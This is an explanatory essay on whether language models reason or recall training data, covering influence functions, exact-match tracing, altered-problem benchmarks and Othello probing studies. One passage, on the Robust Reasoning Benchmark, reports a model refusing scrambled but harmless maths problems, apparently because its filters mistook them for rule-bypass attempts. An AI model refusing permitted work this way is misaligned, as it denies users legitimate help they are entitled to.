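One experiment changed the prompt instead of the corpus. GPT-4o rewrote the instructions so that their phrases were either more common or rarer in the training data. Common phrasing helped a lot on factual questions, where an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 29% with it and 10% with rare phrasing. On GSM8K, rare phrasing raised the same model's score from 6.3% to 7.9%, which is too small a difference to support a rule about reasoning.

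Wang and colleagues also used a simpler count, based on the longest string that precedes each token and appears in the corpus. It explained the models' probabilities less well than phrase pairs did, though *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses it to measure memorization.

### Estimating the effect of one document

To find out whether a document caused an answer, we need to know how probable the answer would have been if the document had counted for more or less in training. The direct test is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the results. Testing 5 million documents this way would take 5 million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Grosse and colleagues adapted to large language models in 2023, estimate the result without retraining.

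Suppose that training finds the parameters θ with the lowest average loss over $N$ documents. Now give one document $x$ a small extra weight ε:

$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, \theta) + \varepsilon L(x, \theta)$$

Setting ε to −1/N removes the document. For very small changes, calculus gives the effect on the parameters, and from that the effect on anything we can calculate from them. If $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, the influence of $x$ on the answer is

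$$I_f(x) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x, \theta^*)$$

The gradient ∇L describes how the loss on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇f does the same for the answer. The Hessian, $H$, describes how the slope of the average loss changes as the parameters change, and so how much changing them would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

In a model with a single parameter, ∇f might be 2, ∇L −0.5 and H 4. Raising the parameter makes both the document and the answer more probable. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.25, so a small extra weight ε on the document raises the answer's log-probability by about 0.25ε. A negative score would mean that the document made the answer less probable. The score doesn't depend on whether the document contains the answer or is even about the same subject.

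In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used a series of approximations to compute scores from the formula.

The formula calculates the effect of a small change in a document's weight in training, and assumes that the effect grows in proportion when the document is removed entirely. It also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss. Developers stop earlier, so the researchers used a variant designed for unfinished training. A bigger obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers replaced it with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer as independent and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much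 smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other its gradients. Even this approximation required estimating about 70 billion numbers for the smaller model, using 100,000 documents.

EK-FAC isn't properly defined for attention, so the estimate covers only the MLP layers. The researchers also compressed the gradients for the questions to fit them in memory. In a 124-million-parameter model, scores with these extra shortcuts correlated at 0.93 with scores from a fuller version of the method. For the two Cohere models, they took the documents' gradients from the base models but the answers and their gradients from versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Their estimate therefore leaves out whatever the fine-tuning data contributed.

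Influence functions also estimate changes in log-probability, not accuracy. To test whether the scores are relevant to accuracy, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading comprehension questions, some of which require adding, subtracting or counting. When they removed the 2,000 most influential examples and trained again, accuracy was 38%. It was 57% when they removed 2,000 at random, and 43% when they chose the examples with a simpler method that compares gradients without the Hessian. In a similar test on multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 74% after removing 2,500 influential examples and 81% after removing random ones. The scores therefore identify examples that matter for accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. Repeating the test on pre-training data would have taken far too much compute.

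### What influenced the answer to (7 − 4) × 7?

Ruis and colleagues asked each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were of types that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The smaller model did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one solved linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. Both models also answered the same 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The factual questions included the name and height of the tallest mountain. Each model got half of its factual questions wrong.

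One of the arithmetic questions was (7 - 4) * 7, with an instruction to think step by step. The smaller model wrote that 7 - 4 = 3 and 3 * 7 = 21, then answered 21. The researchers calculated how much each of 5 million 512-token passages, drawn from every part of pre-training, influenced the probability of this whole response. They divided these influence scores by the response's information content, the negative logarithm of its probability, to make long and short responses comparable.

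They then searched the 500 most influential passages, the top 0.01%, for the answer. For (7 − 4) × 7, they counted the answer as found even if one passage contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another 3 × 7 = 21. A larger model helped with the search, and the researchers checked its results by hand.

| Questions with a match among the most influential passages | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: the answer, in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
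| Reasoning questions: the answer, in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions: a way to calculate slopes, in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7.4% seems to represent two questions, which would be 5% of 40. The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, such as what year a particular library opened, which probably explains its lower figure.

The passages about slopes didn't contain the numbers in the questions. One was a JavaScript function that divides `y2 - y1` by `x2 - x1`, and another was an exam question about the formula. The researchers found seven passages with code for slopes and 13 with equations, and the same ones appeared in the rankings for many questions.

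We would expect that pattern if the models had learned a procedure, since a passage that teaches the slope formula should help with any two points. Ruis and colleagues tested this more generally by comparing the scores of all 5 million passages between pairs of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and reasoning task, a passage that influenced one question tended to have a similar influence on others of the same type. There was no such correlation between most factual questions, or between reasoning questions of different types. To check whether similar wording caused the correlation, the researchers wrote control questions that state the slope of a line and then ask for it. These mostly showed no correlation, though the way the models laid out their steps did account for some of the correlation between the real questions.

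Individual passages also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the information in the response, and the amount varied less from question to question. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models draw on a more general set of documents when they reason. But in the 35-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages accounted for a larger share of the total positive influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The researchers suggest as an explanation that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but they say the result could also be noise. For the reasoning question where influence was most concentrated, the top passage was unrelated to the question.

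Wikipedia and trivia sites supplied many of the most influential passages for factual questions. For reasoning questions, the main sources were mathematics, arXiv, code and StackExchange. StackExchange passages were about ten times as common among the most influential as in the sample overall, and passages from other code sources about twice as common. The StackExchange result broadly fits the code ablations of Zhao and colleagues, who classify its pages as code mixed with explanation, the kind of text they think provides the benefit. Code was also over-represented among the passages that made the answers less probable, so its presence near the top of the ranking doesn't show that code helps overall.

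### Procedures, wording or well-known sums?

The sample of 2.5 billion tokens is a small part of such a model's training data. If the corpus had a trillion tokens, the sample would cover one token in 400 and would probably miss any document that occurs only once. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that this allows the opposite conclusion, that the models rely on a few rare documents that contain the answers but were not in the sample.

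They think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers that weren't influential. A search of part of the sample found passages with at least one of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and a full answer for one. None of these passages was among the 500 most influential for its question. The influential passages were also clearly relevant, the correlations within tasks were strong, and the control questions didn't produce the same pattern. They also argue that it would be odd for a model to need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

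These replies make a strong case against the rare-document explanation for arithmetic. They are less convincing for slopes and equations, where the search found only three intermediate steps in total. If the sample contains almost no answers to those questions, finding none in the top 500 doesn't show that the models ignore stored answers. So the best evidence that stored answers don't matter comes from arithmetic, even though the clearest examples of influential procedures come from slopes.

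In arithmetic, we would expect each passage to have little influence even if the model had memorised the answer, because sums such as 7 − 4 = 3 appear in a huge number of documents and removing any one of them would hardly change the model. We might still expect passages with the sum to rank above unrelated ones. But the scores cover the whole response, and most of the response to (7 − 4) × 7 is wording such as "let's evaluate the expression inside the parentheses", with only a few tokens for the digits 3 and 21. A passage can therefore rank highly by making this style of explanation more probable, without affecting the calculation. Scores calculated only for the tokens "3" and "21" would be a better test.

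The contrast with factual questions is also less clear than the percentages suggest. The top 500 passages didn't contain the answer to a factual question in 45% of cases for the smaller model and 70% for the larger one. The model got half of those questions wrong, which may account for some of the missing answers. But *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues in which influential documents supported a factual answer without stating the fact, by making the people or relations in it more likely. If influential documents can lack the answer even when a model is recalling a fact, then their lacking it for reasoning questions doesn't prove that the model worked the answer out.

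The scores also leave out attention, which moves information between positions. To answer (7 − 4) × 7, a model has to carry both sevens and the four from the question into its steps. Documents that taught the model to do this could have been very important without scoring high. Ruis and colleagues list the role of attention as a question for future work.

Influence scores may also be unreliable. Matlin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that influence estimates depend on the exact query and contain errors when a network's loss doesn't have the simple shape that the theory assumes. They also describe a study in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find which pre-training documents made a 160-million-parameter Pythia model's output toxic. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. The document scores had mixed the effects of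 toxic passages with those of function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens and separated these effects, they could reduce toxicity by a factor of four to ten. Influence functions can therefore find causes in pre-training data, but a document's high score doesn't show which part of it mattered, and a plausible explanation for the score may be wrong.

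In the slope experiment, the correlations across different points and the control questions make it reasonable to think that the formulas in highly ranked passages are what helped the model. Confirming this would require training a model without those passages, or with only the formulas altered. Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence rather than proof, and accept that models may still retrieve answers that appear often enough in the corpus.

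Both explanations can also be right at once. A model might have learned the procedure "work out the brackets, then use the result in the next step" while recalling 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 7 = 21 from memory. The tasks in this study are too simple to show whether a model could solve a longer problem, where choosing the right procedure is the hard part.

A brief search found no repeat of the experiment on another model's pre-training data, although open corpora such as Olmo 3's would now allow one. The closest follow-up, *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), applies EK-FAC influence functions to fine-tuning data, including 17,000 questions with reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1. It therefore addresses which examples help a model after pre-training.

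### Matching text word for word

Open corpora also let researchers look for copied text directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares a response from one of the institute's models with all of that model's training data, including data from mid-training and post-training. It takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. The tool uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A program can therefore look up any phrase quickly, as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

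*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the tool splits the response into tokens and, starting at each word, finds the longest string that also appears in the corpus. It then adjusts the ends of the strings so that no word is cut off, and discards any string that lies inside a longer one. In a short biography of Celine Dion, for example, it finds long matches for her date of birth and her win at the Eurovision Song Contest.

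An exact match between a model's output and its training data shows that the text was available to the model, but not that the model learned it there. The string "7 - 4 = 3" would match many pages whether the model remembers the answer or calculates it. The lack of a match is just as ambiguous, because changing a few words is enough to break one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports this problem in code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was about 30 to 45 points below a competing method's. Each new name splits the snippet into short strings that many files share. The same would happen if a model had learned a procedure and applied it with new names and numbers, so exact matching is poorly suited to finding where procedures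 come from.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) uses the tool on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions in several languages. Little of the output matched the training data word for word. Of the tokens that did match, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in its decision. This is good evidence that the model was not copying long passages. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had stored the decisions, because a decision is only a few words long and would make up a small share of the matches even if it had been stored.

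### Text that teaches a model to copy

A later paper, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), applies influence functions to attention, which Ruis and colleagues had to leave out. It traces the origins of induction heads. An attention head is one of the units within an attention layer, and an induction head is one that continues a repeated pattern. If the text contained "A B" and "A" appears again, the head makes "B" more probable. This is a simple form of the lookup a model needs to reuse a name or number from earlier in a passage.

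The researchers replaced the answer's log-probability in the influence formula with a measure of how well a head does this job, and considered only that head's parameters. They used Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters, which were small enough to retrain, and scored every sample from the part of training in which the heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, slowed or weakened the heads' development, while repeating them sped it up. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Because the researchers retrained the models, these results are much stronger evidence of cause than a ranking alone.

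The influential samples had no obvious connection to reasoning. Many were repetitive LaTeX and XML, and one was a meaningless string that repeated the same four letters. Program-generated text with similar patterns also raised the heads' scores, by 10% to 16% across the four models. This agrees with the experiments on brackets and other meaningless text. The models' ability to use earlier text for prediction rose and fell with the heads' scores.

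But no small set of documents was essential. Models trained without the top samples eventually reached similar scores, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during the study period. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn this kind of copying from ordinary text as a whole, and that repetitive text only speeds up the learning.

They didn't test arithmetic or any other reasoning task, and for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters they inspected the influential samples but didn't retrain. If larger models also use such heads to copy numbers from a question into its solution, then some of the text that helped with (7 − 4) × 7 was XML and gibberish, which a search for answers or procedures would miss.

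## Do models still succeed when a familiar problem is made unfamiliar?

The developers of the best-known models don't release their training data, so outsiders can't trace those models' answers back to documents. They can still run altered-problem tests, in which the experimenter keeps the method that solves a problem, changes something that makes the problem familiar, and compares the scores on the two versions. The syllogism about wugs is a small example. A model that applies the method should do about equally well on both versions, while one that depends on remembered answers or wording should do worse on the new version. The comparison works only if the new version isn't harder for some other reason, which critics of these tests usually dispute.

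### Probable and improbable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". Anyone who knows the shift can decode a message by counting back the same number of places. The steps are the same for an ordinary sentence and for a string of unrelated words, so the content of the message shouldn't matter.

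In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models, because they are trained to predict internet text, would go on favouring probable text when people use them for other tasks. They should therefore be more accurate when the right answer is probable text, when the task is common and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable. One test used shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable. It also did better with a shift of 13, which is over 100 times as common in internet text as a shift of 12. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse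 yet."

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen:

$$p(\text{message} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto p(\text{cipher} \mid \text{message})\; p(\text{message})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every message except the correct one, so the message's probability as English makes no difference. If a decoder is uncertain about some letters, the correct message might fit the cipher only 100 times as well as a wrong one. If the wrong message is also 10,000 times as probable as English, the decoder will rate it 100 times as probable as the correct one. An effect of probability therefore suggests that the decoder's method is unreliable, not that it has no method. GPT-4 still decoded 13% of the improbable sentences correctly, which random guessing would almost never do.

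The same pattern appeared in tasks other than ciphers. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it was improbable. It also gave the correct answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When the task was changed to multiplying 328 by 7/5 and adding 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

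These results predate developers using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained this way. It did much better than the earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. On all four tasks tested, it also tended to write more hidden reasoning before giving an improbable answer.

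o1 coped well with rare tasks. It was about as good at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word (99.9%) as from the first (100%), though the rare version took far more tokens. Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting it alphabetically than in reverse. With less probable messages, it was also better at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 12. They suggest that the preference for probable text may arise as the model writes, or as it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. A model that can run Python code could avoid the problem on ciphers, but a correct answer would then no longer show that the model itself can carry out the steps reliably.

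### Changing the rules

A task can also be familiar because of its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 "counterfactual" tasks, which keep the general procedure but change a usual assumption. One is addition in number bases other than 10. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the second column from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 15 in base 9, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 1 + 1 is 4, so the answer is 43. The procedure is the one children learn for base 10, except that we carry at nine instead of ten.

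The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit additions when prompted to work step by step, with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt.

| Base | No examples | 1 example | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 88.7% |

To check whether models failed because they misinterpreted terms like "base 9", the researchers asked for the number that comes after a given one in each base. GPT-4 got at least 90% of these right, so it mostly interpreted the instruction correctly. Chance can't explain gaps this large either, because each score for addition without examples comes from 1,000 problems.

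A better objection is that the altered task may be harder. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit, that sums in base 9 tend to be slightly longer, and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty. But greater difficulty can't easily explain why one example was enough for base 8 and not for base 9. The two procedures are almost identical, and base 9 is closer to base 10. Base 8 is much more common in text about computers, so familiarity is the more likely explanation. Given enough examples, GPT-4 could use the right procedure for most problems in every base.

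People might do worse in base 9 too. Wu and colleagues expect that people would succeed with enough time to think and revise, but this is only a hypothesis. The gap shows that GPT-4's skill depended on the base, but without human scores under the same conditions, we can't tell whether it depended on the base more than a person's does.

Another task resembles the syllogism in which all dogs are reptiles. The researchers took 81 logic problems whose premises mostly agreed with common sense and rewrote the premises to contradict it. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. All the models tended to be better at judging whether a conclusion followed when the correct answer matched their judgment of whether the conclusion was true. GPT-4 could evidently reason from false premises most of the time, but familiar associations sometimes interfered. Its scores fell further on a version of Python that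 counts list positions from 1 instead of 0 (from 73.5% to 24.8%) and on judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped (from 87.8% to 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%).

Wu and colleagues think reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same answer. Models that did well on the ordinary tasks usually did well on the altered ones too, and most altered scores were above chance. The researchers also warn that the gap between ordinary and altered scores could be larger for rules that are absent from the corpus, since base 9 and altered guitar tunings appear on the web.

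### School problems and contamination

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applies the idea to the school word problems in GSM8K. Changing the names and numbers in a problem helps check for contamination, because a stored answer to a problem about 12 apples is no use when there are 17. Another change adds an irrelevant number, such as the price of the basket in a problem about counting apples. A model that has learned to use every number it is given will get this version wrong, whether or not it saw the original. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) cites *GSM-Symbolic* among the studies that found models' mathematics to be fragile in this way.

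A model's score can drop on altered problems even if it wasn't relying on memorised answers. When the numbers are changed, a wrong answer may come from faulty arithmetic rather than faulty reasoning. A longer or more complicated problem may simply be too hard for the model. Small drops can also be noise. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on a random set of 100 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so scores on two equally difficult sets can easily differ by five points. Experimenters therefore need many versions of each question before they can interpret a drop of that size.

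A stable score after the numbers in a problem are changed doesn't rule out contamination either, because the model may have trained on many problems with the same structure. Olmo 3, for example, trained on variations of the practice problems for MATH. Altered tests lose their value too once developers train models on similar problems.

### Making the problem longer

A method for multiplying should work for numbers of any length. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers grew. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did very badly on larger ones. The result was the same when they trained it on written-out steps,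 and when they trained it for 60 passes through the data, continuing long after accuracy had stopped rising.

The mistakes suggest the models used shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 268 must end in 6 because 7 × 8 = 56. The first digit depends mostly on the first digits. Models often got these digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. Correct answers were also more likely to involve partial calculations that appeared often in the training data. For one problem size the model hadn't trained on, 82.3% of the correct answers came after at least one mistake in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match pieces of a calculation to pieces they have seen, without learning the general procedure.

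Fine-tuned GPT-3's failure on larger numbers is strong evidence that it hadn't learned a procedure that works at any length. The match with training data is weaker evidence, because it is only a correlation. Dziri and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that we should expect models to fail on long problems, because small errors build up over many steps. But the same is true of a person who knows the method and sometimes slips, so a steep fall in accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a model lacks the method or carries it out imperfectly.

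The same difficulty came up in a well-known dispute about models trained to reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested them on puzzles that could be enlarged one step at a time by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. It compared them with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero, although the reasoning models could solve somewhat larger puzzles before they failed.

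The puzzle with disks is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for 15. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the ten-disk puzzle on about 36% of attempts and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. Occasional slips could therefore make its score fall to almost zero even if it used the correct method throughout.

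*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, further objects that some answers were too long for the models to write out, that some puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. It argues that the experiments failed to distinguish "reasoning from typing". The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, because a zero on them is not evidence about a model's ability. The limit on output can explain only the failures where the full answer would exceed it.

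The reply recommends accepting solutions in other forms, which could include a program that prints the moves. This would test whether a model knows the method separately from whether it can carry it out without error. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard textbook examples, so a model could produce one from memory. Testing both abilities would require a puzzle that has no published solution and is small enough for the model to write out every move.

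### What newer models do

These results come from models from 2023 to 2025, so they don't show that the same weaknesses persist. More recent tests cover newer models, but none repeats the older experiments exactly.

The closest test is the Robust Reasoning Benchmark, for which Golikov and colleagues disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They used 13 reversible changes that don't alter the mathematics. Some reverse the order of the words or the letters in each word, some mix two problems together, and some write the text in a grid that has to be read in a zigzag. The prompt includes instructions for undoing the change, and the model then has to solve the problem.

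GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, perhaps because its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. Smaller open models did much worse. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%, and some models scored zero on changes that break words into separate letters. Even the strongest models had trouble with certain layouts. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

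Golikov and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it ran past about 32,000 tokens. This limit may explain some failures, such as those of Nemotron-7B on text arranged around the edge of a rectangle, where it wrote 27,000 tokens on average and got nothing right. The limit is a weaker explanation for Qwen3-30B, which scored about 1% on the vertical grid while averaging only 13,000 tokens. They call the changes trivial for a person with pen and paper, but a person copying out a whole problem letter by letter would probably make mistakes too.

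GPT-5.4's small losses are good evidence that it doesn't need a problem in its usual format. They are weaker evidence about mathematical reasoning, because the problems and their answers were already public, so a model could unscramble a problem and then reproduce a memorised answer. The benchmark also doesn't test the weakness that McCoy and colleagues found. The text to be recovered is always a sensible mathematics problem, so a bias towards probable text would help the model. Testing whether the weakness persists would require giving the newest models ciphers that decode to improbable messages.

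A second experiment in the same study kept the wording of the problems unchanged but had the models solve several unrelated ones in a single answer, with only the last one scored. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they solved it alone, while the commercial models were less affected. The open models that the team examined still directed some attention to the earlier problems. A model can therefore have a method that works on a short problem but apply it less reliably after a lot of other text.

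*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied much smaller changes, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, to eight standard benchmarks. On the six multiple-choice ones, the worst change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The worst paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These figures overstate the typical effect because they cover only the most harmful change in each group, and random variation alone would make the worst of several results look bad. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it more sensitive to the changes.

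To measure how much rewording matters, Romanou and colleagues divide the variation in a model's results into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D)\big]$$

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and D is the question. The first part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the same question getting different results in different wordings. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all ten wordings and another in five of the ten. The total variance is 0.1875, and the second part accounts for 0.125, or two thirds. For real models, that share was up to half. But the team ran each test only once, so the second part also includes any variation between repeated runs of the same wording.

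Sensitivity to typos shows that scores depend partly on presentation. It is weak evidence about whether a model has learned a method, since a typo can make a question harder to read without changing how to solve it.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) changes facts about the world instead of the wording of a problem. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another model, GPT-5.4, divides each answer into claims, checks whether the text supports each causal link between them, and scores the answer against a list of points that a good explanation should cover. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1.

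Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault was a missing link between a cause and its supposed effect. Some of these answers also fell back on how the real world works, including 14.5% of GPT-5.5's and 30% to 39% of the other models'.

WhatIfBench has no familiar version of each question, so nobody can tell how much of GPT-5.5's shortfall comes from the imaginary premise and how much from the difficulty of explaining any long chain of events. Its score of 64.6 also doesn't mean that it fails a third of the time. The grader comes from the same company as the highest-scoring model. The grader's scores agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between people), but Wang and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool, not a way to determine what is true.

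Together, the newer tests suggest that the strongest models depend much less on how a problem is usually presented than smaller open models do. They don't show whether the large performance gaps between common and rare rules found in 2023 have closed, because none of them tests the same calculation under both.

### Problems with no published solution

Altered problems start from something the model has probably seen, whereas the corpus can't contain the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Failure on an unsolved problem shows very little, since the best mathematicians have failed too. A correct solution would rule out recall of a finished answer, which is the hardest explanation to exclude on an ordinary benchmark.

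Testing a model on problems with no published solution wouldn't rule out all help from the corpus. A proof may combine known techniques that have never appeared together, much as a model in the earlier experiments on chains of facts could use a fact it had only seen alone. Because the combination would be new, the proof would still be evidence for one of the stronger claims about reasoning. But the answer to an obscure question may already exist unnoticed in an old paper, perhaps in different notation, so the test should include a thorough search of the literature.

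The solution must also be right. When a developer says its model has proved a theorem, other mathematicians or a proof checker need to confirm the proof. A proof in Lean gives strong assurance that every step follows, but someone has to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one people wanted to prove, because a small mistake in translation can make a difficult problem easy.

Even a verified proof of a new result doesn't show how reliably the model could repeat the success or how much of the reasoning was its own. One success in ten attempts is very different from one in 10,000, especially if people picked out the good attempt. If a mathematician supplied the central idea, the model may have done only the routine work. Developers can settle much of this by publishing the prompts, the failed attempts and the amount of human help.

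## What do the model's internal computations show?

Tests with altered problems use only a model's answers, but researchers can also examine the network's internal computations. At each token position, a transformer holds a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer updates them, and the last layer turns them into probabilities for the next token. Any intermediate result the model computes, such as the fact that all wugs are feps, should be encoded somewhere in these numbers.

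Researchers study the activations with two methods. They train a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a particular piece of information from the activations. In an intervention, they change the activations while the model is running to test whether it uses that information.

### A board the model never saw

The best-known use of both methods involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

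Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, with no rules or picture of the board. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a new network trained without any game that opens with C5, a quarter of all possible games, made almost as few mistakes on games outside its training data.

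The network might still have relied on many small regularities in the lists of moves. To test whether it kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. A more complex probe misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer. A probe that complex might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, so the team also tried it on a network with random parameters, where it misclassified a quarter of the squares. The trained network must therefore have done most of the reconstruction.

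*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Accuracy in the best layer rose from about 75% to 99.6%. This coding suits the task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. The result also strengthens the evidence that the model itself represents the board, since a linear probe can do very little computation of its own.

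Both teams then intervened. They changed the activations so that the probe reported a different colour on one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues did this by simple addition:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $d$ is a direction that the probe associates with a label such as "mine", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. After the change, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Li and colleagues used a more complicated method and got similar results, even on boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59). No training game passes through such a board, so this is strong evidence that the network uses its record of the squares to predict moves.

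The network seems to use shortcuts as well as its internal board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board first appears. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues are enough at that stage, because more and more of the empty squares are legal moves. Yet changing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game.

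Othello is a toy setting where all the text follows from a few rules and knowing the board helps with every prediction. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they too represented the board, so the result doesn't depend on one small network. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses text a little closer to ordinary writing, and reports that small models trained on artificial school word problems work out which quantities a question needs before they write the solution. But neither result shows that a model trained on web pages does anything similar with what those pages describe.

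### From Dallas to Austin

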